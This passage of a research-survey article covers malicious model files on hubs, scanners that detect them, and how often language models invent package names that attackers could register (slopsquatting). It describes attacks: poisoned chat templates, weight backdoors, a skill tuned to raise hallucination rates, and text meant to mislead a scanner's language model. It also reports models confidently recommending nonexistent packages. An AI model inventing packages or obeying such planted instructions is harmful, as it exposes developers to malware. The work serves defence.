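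Pinning also protects against later changes by a model's publisher. Anyone who had pinned one of the Mir2k models before November 26 would have kept the clean chat template, but they would also have kept the malicious program hidden in the file.

That example also shows the main limitation of pinning: it preserves the developer's first choice, even if that choice was bad. Pinning also doesn't cover anything the pinned files download when they run. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from another website, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository.

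If an honest publisher deletes a model, a pinned program stops working. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend that organisations check important models and keep copies in storage they control. Having a copy also removes the temptation to delete the pin as a quick fix.

### Copies and descendants

Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. As KIberblick points out, people who downloaded a file still have it and can upload it again. One of the timdedid models was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. Antipov reports that a copy of the most downloaded fake Qwen2 model remained available under another Hugging Face account.

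Exact copies are easy to identify because they have the same fingerprint as the original. If somebody fine-tunes a model or converts it to another format, the fingerprint changes, and whether the result is still harmful depends on how the attacker poisoned the original:

- A command in a pickle file, or a program attached to the end of a GGUF file, normally goes no further, because the program that saves the new model writes a fresh file from the weights.
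- An instruction in a chat template usually survives, since fine-tuning and conversion programs tend to copy the template along with the model.
- A backdoor in the weights can survive both processes.

The largest study of this spread looked at flagged models in general, most of which may never have had a malicious uploader. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in January 2026 in a database run by the security company Protect AI. They call these models vulnerable, a term for three kinds of threat: code that runs when a file loads, hidden changes to a model's architecture that respond to a trigger, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. They then searched for the models in four places.

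| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The GitHub figures can overstate the danger because they count any file that contains a flagged model's name. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 references, is a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for software tests. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that weren't tests, 817 of the original 5,040 repositories remained. The flagged model with the most descendants is YOLO11, an image-recognition model published by its developer, Ultralytics. The study is therefore better evidence of how far a model can spread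 after a scanner has flagged it than of how many malicious models are in use.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged models had a known fine-tuned descendant, and four models accounted for about half of the 419 descendants. These counts rely on people declaring which model they started from, so the true numbers are probably higher. Protect AI's database also listed 43 of the descendants, or about 10%, compared with roughly 1% of all the repositories it had scanned. The rate may be higher simply because the descendants use the same risky file format as their parents.

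One model, which classifies text as positive or negative, turned up in all four places. Protect AI had flagged it for code that could run when its pickle file loads. It had been downloaded more than 655,000 times, referenced 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories, fine-tuned into 24 descendants and used in 82 hosted applications. Only four of the descendants had switched to safetensors, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other 20 may have inherited the vulnerability. But a descendant that uses pickle wouldn't contain the parent's code unless somebody had added it again. The greater danger is to programs that load the original, as some of the hosted applications do.

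Nguyen and colleagues also examined how developers' code used the flagged models. They found no recurring pattern of programs checking where a model came from or whether it was safe, and some programs enabled remote code in the same line that loaded the model. Their method picked out the most common patterns, so it could have missed checks that few projects used. Still, the finding suggests that few developers add their own check before loading a model.

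## Scanning model hubs for malicious files

Few developers check a model before loading it, so most depend on the hub's checks. Hugging Face scans every file users upload, with help from several security companies. The scanners catch many malicious files, but they also flag so many harmless ones that a warning by itself is weak evidence of an attack.

### Reading a file without running it

A pickle file can run code as soon as Python loads it, so a scanner has to examine the file without loading it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes the usual method, which is to decode the file's instructions without running them and list every function they would import.

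The scanner then compares these functions with a denylist and an allowlist. The denylist contains functions known to be dangerous, such as the one that passes commands to the operating system. The allowlist contains functions that ordinary models need, such as PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor. Many functions are on neither list, and the scanner's developers must decide whether to flag them. A scanner that ignores them misses any dangerous function that nobody has thought to list, but one that flags them also flags harmless models that use an unusual library.

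Hugging Face shows a pickle file's imports next to it and highlights suspicious ones. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scan starts whenever somebody saves a new version of a repository, and it can take a few minutes. A file without a badge isn't necessarily clean, because its scan may be pending or may have failed. If a scanner finds one unsafe file, the site displays a warning for the whole repository. Hugging Face calls the pickle scan "not 100% foolproof", maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, and leaves the final decision to the user.

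### Hugging Face's scanning partners

Hugging Face also runs ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, on every file. In August 2025 Cisco announced that ClamAV could detect dangerous loading instructions in common model formats, and that Cisco would scan every public file on the hub. Hugging Face still warns in its documentation that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, but that warning is out of date.

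Three other companies also provide results. Protect AI joined in October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. JFrog followed in March 2025 with a scanner that analyses what any code in a model file does, because such code isn't always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog claimed at the product launch that its method eliminates over 96% of false alarms and had found 25 malicious models that other scanners missed, SecurityBrief US reports. In October 2025 VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, added its results to the file pages (VirusTotal, 2025).

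Some of these scans use the same tools, so a file that passes all of them has not necessarily passed that many independent tests. VirusTotal, for example, also uses ClamAV and has been adding support for PickleScan, the open-source tool behind Hugging Face's own pickle scan.

Researchers have repeatedly evaded scanners that rely on lists, and at least one attacker has evaded Hugging Face's scanners too. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that the fake Qwen2 model that opened a reverse shell in March stayed up for three days without any of Hugging Face's scanners detecting it.

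### Harmless models that look dangerous

False alarms are common even on well-known models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files from recent repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The hub had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious.

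Popular models are the least likely to be malicious, so the "unsafe" label may well be more accurate for less popular ones. But a user who sees "caution" on a third of popular pickle files will probably learn to ignore it.

Most of the 21 were YOLO image-recognition models. They use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object, to find the method that runs one component of the network. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous, so a scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish harmless uses from malicious ones.

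Users could avoid the problem by refusing pickle files, but they would lose many models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies identified pickle files differently, but the gap suggests that developers are moving away from the format for new models while older pickle models stay in use.

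PyTorch's weights-only mode doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kellas and colleagues found that it would block at least one model in 15% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they examined. Some libraries turn it off so their models will load.

### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to replace the single allowlist with one for each library. A library's source code defines the classes, or types of object, that its models consist of. PickleBall can therefore work out which functions a genuine model needs before anyone opens a model file:

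1. It puts the class of the expected model in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has its own method for rebuilding objects.
3. If so, it permits model files to import and call the function that this method specifies, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
4. If not, it permits files to import the class, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
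5. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

Suppose a library's `Model` class has one attribute, a `Tensor`, and `Tensor` specifies a function that reads weights from a file. The policy lets a file import `Model` and call that function. Nothing in `Model` leads to the function that runs operating-system commands, so a file that tries to call it fails.

PickleBall replaces Python's own pickle reader on the user's machine and enforces this policy. If a file imports something the policy doesn't permit, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if the forbidden import is only for something unneeded, such as leftover training settings.

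The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Ali and Case later ran PickleScan on the same files.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models loaded or passed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (denylist) | 75 of 84 (89%) | 236 of 252 (94%) |
| PickleScan (both kinds of list) | 79 of 84 (94%) | 236 of 252 (94%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 84 of 84 (100%) | 157 of 252 (62%) |
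| PickleBall | 84 of 84 (100%) | 201 of 252 (80%) |

PickleBall wrongly blocked 51 harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Of these, 44 were YOLO models, mostly blocked because the files and the library used different names for the same component, which looks fixable. PickleBall loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries. It also loaded 17 of 18 models made with flair, a library for analysing text, while the weights-only mode loaded none.

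PickleBall's perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because none of the 84 supposedly malicious files was designed to defeat it. Earlier scanners had found 82 of them, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. Ali and Case found that one of the 84 wasn't malicious, as did Qin and colleagues. An attacker might also do harm using only functions that PickleBall permits, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

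PickleBall is fast enough for practical use. It took a median of 14 seconds to produce a policy, which it needs to do only when the library changes, and it slowed loading by about 2%. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them, and users need to know which library a model belongs to. PickleBall would be easier to adopt if the libraries' developers published the policies.

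### DITTO: judging how a model uses a function

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, is a scanner that takes account of what a file does with each function:

1. It starts to load the file with the machine-learning library that a user would use, then takes over before any pickle instruction runs. This way it examines the same instructions that the user's program would carry out.
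2. It simulates the instructions. It carries out routine steps, but only records what would happen when the file imports a function, calls one, or changes an existing object.
3. It discards steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's allowlist. It keeps the others, along with any earlier steps they depend on. This shortens the record by 89% on average.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, which judges whether they are consistent with rebuilding a model.

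Three list-based scanners had flagged the YOLO11 file. The language model correctly classified it as harmless because `getattr` fetched a method from an image-detection component and nothing in the file then accessed the network or other files.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models that includes PickleBall's dataset. DITTO's results are averages over three runs, and the error rates cover only the files each scanner successfully analysed.

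| Scanner | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 of 1,051 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.2 seconds |
| PickleScan | 1,033 of 1,051 | 0% | 28.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Fickling (allowlist) | 1,039 of 1,051 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.2 seconds |
| DITTO | 1,051 of 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 seconds |

DITTO flags models but does not block them, so all the harmless models still load. A user who rejected every flagged model would lose about seven of the 959.

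The benchmark probably makes the older scanners look worse than they are, because it includes the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe" and nine attacks designed to expose gaps in existing scanners. PickleScan's false-alarm rate was only 6% when Ali and Case tested it on PickleBall's harmless models. Qin and colleagues probably got a higher figure partly because they counted warnings about unfamiliar functions.

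DITTO's accuracy depends on its language model. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of DeepSeek's 20 false alarms over the three runs, its reasoning described the file as harmless but its verdict was "likely malicious".

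An attacker's file may include text written to mislead a language model that reads it. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but a real attacker could keep trying until something worked.

### Running the model under observation

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs each model, which avoids the problem of interpreting its file. It loads and uses the model in an isolated process and records the system calls made. It then looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

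ModelShield raised no false alarms on PickleBall's 252 harmless models, but it detected only 47 of the 84 supposedly malicious ones. Most of the other 37 did nothing harmful when they ran. Sixteen, for example, only printed a message. Whether a scanner should flag these depends on whether it is meant to find attacks or any unexpected code. But some of the misses were real failures. Four files contained code for Windows, and ModelShield runs only on Linux.

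Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. ModelScan detected 12 of these and PickleScan 23. The 41 can't show how many malicious models ModelShield misses, because they are the ones it found. For a fairer test, the researchers also checked a sample of 10,000 models with four other scanners. The sample contained eight malicious models, and ModelShield detected five of them.

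*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar tool, which flagged 23 of 77,974 Hugging Face models. All 23 were malicious, but the study doesn't establish how many malicious models the tool missed.

Running every model takes longer than reading its files, but a large hub could still do it. ModelShield took a median of 12 seconds per model, excluding the download, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day.

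### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate that sounds tiny can still produce far more false alarms than real detections. As an illustration, take the five malicious repositories that Düzgün found among 3.27 million, and imagine a scanner that catches all five but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless repositories. It would raise about 3,270 false alarms. The share of its warnings that were correct would be

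$$\frac{5}{5 + 3{,}270} \approx 0.15\%$$

or about one in 655. If a person needed ten minutes to check each warning, the whole list would take about 14 working weeks. At DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, there would be nearly 23,000 false alarms.

Five is almost certainly an undercount for the whole hub, since Düzgün was looking for particular attacks on GGUF files. In the sample of 10,000 models, Ali and Case found that the four other scanners together flagged 565, of which eight (about one in 71) were malicious. If eight in every 10,000 of the hub's 3.27 million repositories were malicious, there would be about 2,600 malicious repositories, and about 44% of the imaginary scanner's warnings would be correct.

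The share of models that are malicious therefore depends heavily on what counts as malicious. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face as real-world malware, or about one in every 50,000 models they scanned. Many of the rest may have been tests or demonstrations.

According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. At the rate in Ali and Case's sample, four million models would include only about 3,200 malicious ones. Most of the flagged models were therefore probably built in a risky or merely unusual way rather than designed as attacks.

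A hub can reduce the work by running a fast scanner on every file and a slower, more accurate one on the files that the first one flags. The second scan removes false alarms but can't catch a malicious file that the fast scanner missed.

### What file scans miss

A pickle file with altered weights can contain the same instructions as a clean one, so none of these tools would detect the difference. Kellas and colleagues state that PickleBall is not meant to stop such attacks.

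The poisoned chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested import no functions, so they give a pickle scanner nothing to compare with its lists.

A repository can also become harmful after a scan, as Mir2k's did. Hugging Face scans each new version, but a developer who checks the label and downloads the model later may get different files, unless they pin the version they checked. Scans also don't cover code stored on another site, such as the command that the fake Privacy Filter fetched.

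## How often language models invent package names, and why

Scanning model hubs does not protect against slopsquatting. The danger of slopsquatting depends on how often language models recommend nonexistent packages and whether they repeat the same names. Published rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mainly because researchers counted different things and asked different kinds of questions.

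### How a model arrives at a name

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software running the model picks one of the more likely tokens. A package name usually takes several steps.

Suppose a user wants to add a feature to a website built with Flask, a Python framework, and the model has already written `pip install flask-`. Flask-Login, Flask-Mail and Flask-Cors are all real packages, and the training text contains many more names of this form, so the word for almost any common website feature is a likely continuation. The command works only if somebody has published a package with the resulting name, but the model produces the name in the same way, and the answer looks just as confident, whether or not the package exists. The model doesn't check PyPI unless it has a tool for doing so.

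Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, attribute hallucinated names partly to the randomness in this process. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the software pick less likely tokens more often, can make hallucination worse. At the highest temperature the researchers could set, the hallucination rate reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Some open models invented more names than they got right.

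But their full study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), also shows that randomness can't be the main cause. Limiting the models to the most likely tokens slightly raised the hallucination rate. If a hallucinated name is the most likely continuation, removing the randomness makes the model produce it every time.

Most hallucinated names also differ too much from real ones to be typing errors. Spracklen and colleagues compared 76,489 hallucinated Python names with the 20,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. Only 13% were within two single-character changes of a real name, while 49% were at least six changes away. Another 9% were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that had since disappeared from PyPI, though the researchers had expected many to.

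Models can often recognise a hallucinated name when asked about it directly. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mix of real and hallucinated names from their own answers and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama called nearly everything valid. So a model may recommend a package that it would reject if the user asked a follow-up question.

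Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names, which none of the above explains.

One cause of invented names is confusion between packages and modules. A Python package can have different names for installation and import. Developers install `scikit-learn`, for example, but write `import sklearn` in their code. Tutorials are full of import lines, so a model may learn the module's name better than the package's and put it in an install command. The `sklearn` mix-up is harmless because scikit-learn's developers hold both names on PyPI, but developers of other packages may not have done the same.

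The other is a naming convention that models apply too broadly. On npm, a name such as `@ember/service` normally refers to a package called "service" that belongs to the owner of the "@ember" scope. Programs that use Ember, a JavaScript framework, do import a module by that name, but it comes inside Ember's main package, so there is nothing separate to install. Models recommend installing it anyway because most names of that form belong to real packages. Nobody outside the Ember organisation can publish under its scope, so an attacker couldn't use this name either.

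Companies train their models on much the same public web pages, so either cause could lead several models to the same wrong name. Churilov proposes these explanations but doesn't test them.

### Two ways to count

Researchers report hallucination rates per mention or per response:

$$r_{\text{mention}} = \frac{\text{mentions of hallucinated names}}{\text{all package mentions}}$$

$$r_{\text{response}} = \frac{\text{responses with at least one hallucinated name}}{\text{all responses}}$$

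Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 40 of its answers contain a total of 80 package mentions. Four of those mentions are hallucinated, and they occur in three answers. The model's hallucination rate is 5% per mention but 3% per response.

The rate per response is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is the chance that the next answer contains a name an attacker could exploit. The rate per mention shows how far to trust each name. If researchers pool results from several models, the rate per mention also gives more weight to models that mention more packages. Djire, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. A Qwen model with only 1.5 billion weights produced the most package mentions, 100,896, of which 48% were hallucinated. It therefore raised the pooled rate more than a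 model with the same error rate but fewer mentions would have.

### The baseline from 2023 and 2024

Most later researchers compare their results with those of Spracklen and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024, three from OpenAI and 13 that anyone could download. Half of their questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They had Llama 2 write the other half from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models answered the Python questions and 14 answered the JavaScript ones, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

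Only about 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked for package names directly. They gave each model its own code back and asked which packages the code needed, then repeated the original question and asked which packages would help. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages.

The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were hallucinated. The hallucinated mentions included 205,474 different names. The average rate was at least 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and a small version of DeepSeek had the lowest rate among the open models, 13.63%. The overall rate is close to the open models' average because open models made up most of the sample.

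The commercial rate was much lower than an earlier estimate by Bar Lanyado, who found in 2024 that 24.2% of GPT-4's package recommendations were hallucinated. Lanyado used different questions, which can change the rate a lot.

Spracklen and colleagues may have missed some hallucinated names, because they counted any name on the registry as real, even if an attacker had put it there. But they may also have raised the hallucination rate by asking models outright for packages. Their method produced almost four package mentions per code sample, and a model asked for a list tends to supply one even if the code needs no packages. They chose these questions to imitate a user whose program has failed because a package is missing, so their results are a better guide to that situation than to code a model writes without being asked about packages.

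The researchers also tested whether the same names recur by taking 500 questions that had already led to a hallucinated name and asking each one ten more times. The name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker could easily find the persistent names, and anyone who asked the same question would be likely to get them too. However, the test doesn't show how often a name recurs when another user words the question differently. It is also weak evidence of what users of other models would see, since 81% of the hallucinated names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

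### A replication in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. The November version of the study checks each name directly against PyPI and npm, using two methods for each registry, and repeats the check at least 12 hours later. It also compares dates, so a package published after the model invented its name still counts as hallucinated.

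| Model | Rate per mention | Rate per response | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

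The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how the two rates fit together. The model produced 1,098 hallucinated mentions. If these were 3.63% of all its mentions, the total was

$$\frac{1{,}098}{0.0363} \approx 30{,}200$$

The model gave 39,969 responses, and about 935 of them (2.34%) contained the 1,098 hallucinated mentions, or roughly 1.2 each. The rate per response is lower than the rate per mention because the model mentioned only about three packages for every four responses, since many answers needed no package.

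Even at Haiku's rate, an attacker would have many names to choose from, since the model's 1,098 mentions included 605 different ones. Churilov estimates that the experiment cost about $1,160 in fees for all five models.

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models have caught up. The conclusion about open models rests on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion weights and is far larger than the open models in the earlier study. Small models still do much worse. The eight that Djire and colleagues tested in 2026 invented package names at an average rate of 24.7% per mention for Python.

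The newer rates are also hard to compare directly with those from 2024. Churilov used the same questions as Spracklen and colleagues but took package names only from install commands and import lines in the responses, without the earlier study's step of asking the models for a list. As a result, Haiku averaged fewer than one package mention per response, compared with almost four in the earlier study. GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and Haiku's 3.63% are nearly equal, but GPT-4 Turbo's rate under the newer method is unknown. If asking for lists inflated the 2024 rates, the newer models could be worse than the older ones.

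The same difference may help explain why the two studies disagree about programming languages. Spracklen and colleagues found more hallucinated names in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), and thought this was because npm has many more packages. Churilov found more in Python for all five models, and suggests that Python's less consistent naming gives models more ways to go wrong. But import lines are a less reliable guide to package names in Python, where a module's name may differ from its package's. Churilov removed the mismatches listed in a table of about 1,157 common modules, but rarer ones still count as hallucinations, so the Python rates are probably somewhat too high.

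Both studies found higher rates for questions about newer or less familiar subjects. All five of Churilov's models did worse on the "recent" questions, and for the questions written by Llama 2, the combined rate rose from 4.79% to 5.44%. The recent questions date from around 2023, long before these models came out, so an early training cutoff, the obvious explanation in 2024, fits these results less well. The recent set left out packages that had already been popular for years, so a shortage of training text about the packages that remained may matter more than their age.

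The Stack Overflow questions produced lower rates: 2.28% for the older set and 3.10% for the recent one. Companies may have trained their models on those pages, and the full set of test questions has been public since January 2025. New questions might therefore produce higher rates.

### Refusals and import names

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per mention in Churilov's study but the lowest per response. Its rate per response is low largely because of refusals, which in Churilov's count include empty answers and answers without usable code. Such responses can't contain a hallucinated package, but they still count in the total. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 2.15% to about 3.1% of responses, which puts it in the middle of the five models.

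The rate per mention excludes refusals, but refusals can still distort it. If a model refuses the questions most likely to produce hallucinated names, it looks more reliable than it is. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, so its high refusal rate may also result from that setting.

Import names distort the count in the other direction. A model may write correct code that imports a module whose name differs from its package's. A researcher who searches PyPI for the module's name may find nothing and count a hallucination, even though the code works. The name becomes dangerous only if somebody tries to install it. Churilov therefore excludes a known module name if it appears only in import lines, but keeps it if any response gives it as a package to install.

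Earlier versions of the study lacked this rule and relied on old lists of packages. For Haiku, the November version removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions that the earlier versions had counted as hallucinated:

- In 189 cases, the model had correctly imported a module whose name differs from its package's.
- Another 51 referred to real packages that the old lists had left out.
- In 44 cases, the name broke the registry's rules, for example by containing a space.
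- Churilov couldn't classify 11 mentions, and the last one was just another way of spelling a real package's name.

This lowered Haiku's rate from 4.62% to 3.63% per mention, and the other models' rates also fell by about a fifth. The study also misses some hallucinated names, because Churilov reads only the first package in each `pip install` command and doesn't look for commands from other installers such as uv and yarn.

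Modules in Python's standard library can also be miscounted as hallucinations, because they come with Python and most of them aren't on PyPI. Djire and colleagues calculated that this mistake would have raised their average Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov checked for it and found no cases.

### Names that several models invent

Churilov found 2,282 different hallucinated names, including 104 that all five models produced. These shared names make up less than 5% of the list but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or about 42%. An attacker couldn't register all 104, because four of the 16 npm names are in Ember's scope and PyPI's naming rules block some of the 88 Python names.

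About half of the 104 names, which account for most of the shared mentions, are a single character away from a real package. Spracklen and colleagues found that few hallucinated names look like typos, but they compared names with only the 20,000 most popular Python packages, while Churilov used every package on both registries. With about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, many short names will be one character away from a real package.

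The overlap between any two models' hallucinated names is fairly small. Churilov divides the number of hallucinated names that both models produced by the number that either produced, and the average is 22%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap most, at 34%, which could come from similar training data or similar ways of constructing names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlap by only 18%, even though the same company made them. An attacker who studies one model will miss most of the names that another invents, but the names that models share are also the ones they produce most often.

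### Questions about packages that don't exist

All these rates come from questions in which the user describes a task and lets the model choose the package. Models do far worse when the user asks for a nonexistent package by name.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no correct program could satisfy. Some asked for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others for packages or features that didn't exist. The researchers gave these requests to 17 open models, along with 91 similar but solvable ones. A correct answer to an impossible request had to point out the problem. If the model gave a warning but then wrote the code anyway, the researchers counted the response as a hallucination.

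In one case, a user on a deadline asked for help with a nonexistent npm package for loading a program's settings. Sixteen of the 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, but when asked about another nonexistent package, it attributed the package to Microsoft. A developer who believed this claim would have little reason to check the registry.

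Larger models were much better at spotting impossible tasks but only somewhat better at spotting nonexistent software. On theoretically impossible tasks, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion weights to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This makes sense, because a model can work out from general principles that an algorithm can't exist, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether somebody has published a package under a plausible name.

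The wording of a request also affected how often the models hallucinated. They caught 86% of misspelled package names, perhaps because each had a well-known correct spelling, but they wrote code for correctly spelled fictional packages 94% of the time. Hallucinations were 21 percentage points more common when the user presented a task as routine work than when they asked a question. About two thirds of all hallucinated answers contained no warning.

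Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the answers. It agreed with human judges on 130 of 138 test cases, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such high rates. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 solvable requests, so they had a lot of room to be more cautious before unnecessary refusals became a problem.

Smaller tests suggest that some models resist these questions better. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a coding model on a local machine by asking it for ten nonexistent packages, and the model tried to install only one of them under the requested name. The paper counts the other nine cases as successes. That is generous, because in three of them the model chose a similar name that the researchers also considered hallucinated or suspicious. In the other six, it switched to a real package.

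DepScope, which makes a package-checking tool for coding agents, tested commercial models in April 2026 with 30 names that models were already known to invent. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended none, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended 12 each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended 17. Haiku invented names less often than Sonnet in Churilov's study, so a model that seldom invents names may still accept one that somebody else supplies. But with only 30 names, the difference between Haiku and Sonnet could be chance, and Opus's true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

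These rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary request goes wrong, since few people ask for packages that don't exist. But a developer might copy a hallucinated name from one model's answer and ask another model how to use it. The second model would often write instructions for the package instead of catching the mistake.

### Instructions that raise the rate

An attacker may also be able to make a model invent more package names. Hsu, Yu and colleagues did this in *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) using skills, downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent. Their skills encouraged the model to be imaginative or thorough and didn't mention any particular package, so they contained nothing obviously malicious.

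The researchers started with an ordinary skill for writing Python and used a language model to produce many variations of it. They tried each variation on a small set of questions, kept the ones that led to the most hallucinated names, and varied those again, repeating this process for 50 rounds. They then tested the winning skill on other questions.

The altered skill raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B responses containing a hallucinated name to 57.76%, from 3.53% with the ordinary skill. It also raised GPT-5's rate from 1.28% to 29.29%, although the researchers had developed it using only the Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose only slightly, from 16.43% to 17.74%.

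The altered skill also made the Qwen model repeat invented names more often. The share of hallucinated names that were distinct fell from 74% to 54%, so an attacker would have fewer names to register.

Hsu and colleagues found that adding a sentence such as "use as much imagination as possible" to a skill did little by itself. The large increases came from the long search, which sometimes produced odd or pushy wording that a careful reader might notice. When the researchers rewrote the skill to look natural, a user would have trouble seeing anything wrong with the text, and the Qwen model's rate rose only to 8.26%, which is still more than double the original rate.

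### Newer models

There appears to be no published hallucination rate for the frontier models released since Churilov's test in April 2026. The nearest evidence comes from studies of a related problem, in which models recommend the wrong version of a real package.

Sonatype, which sells software supply-chain security, reports in *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* that even the best models without access to current package data made up about one in 16 (about 6%) of their dependency recommendations. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Sonatype asked them how to upgrade packages that a project already used, so a made-up recommendation could be a nonexistent version of a real package. The rate therefore isn't comparable with Churilov's 3.63% to 5.02%.

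Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as coding agents. They gave each agent 60 tasks that called for popular packages and recorded whether it chose the latest version. Opus picked an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek in 39%.

The agents made most of their errors when they relied on memory. For npm and PyPI packages, they mostly used commands that fetch the latest version from the registry, and neither agent chose an outdated version in any run. GitHub Actions, a service for automating tasks on GitHub, has no such command, so the agents wrote the version numbers from memory, and every one was out of date.

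The rate of hallucinated names may not fall in the same way. A command such as `npm install` looks up a package's current version, but the agent still has to supply the name, which can come from memory. Sharma and colleagues also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a nonexistent Java package without checking the registry, and it tried to do so.

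## From an invented name to an installed package

A hallucinated name does no harm until somebody's machine downloads an attacker's code under that name. Churilov breaks the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models programming questions and collects the package names that don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these names.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a similar one, for code.
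4. The answer includes the name.
5. The developer's installer finds the name on the registry and downloads the package.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

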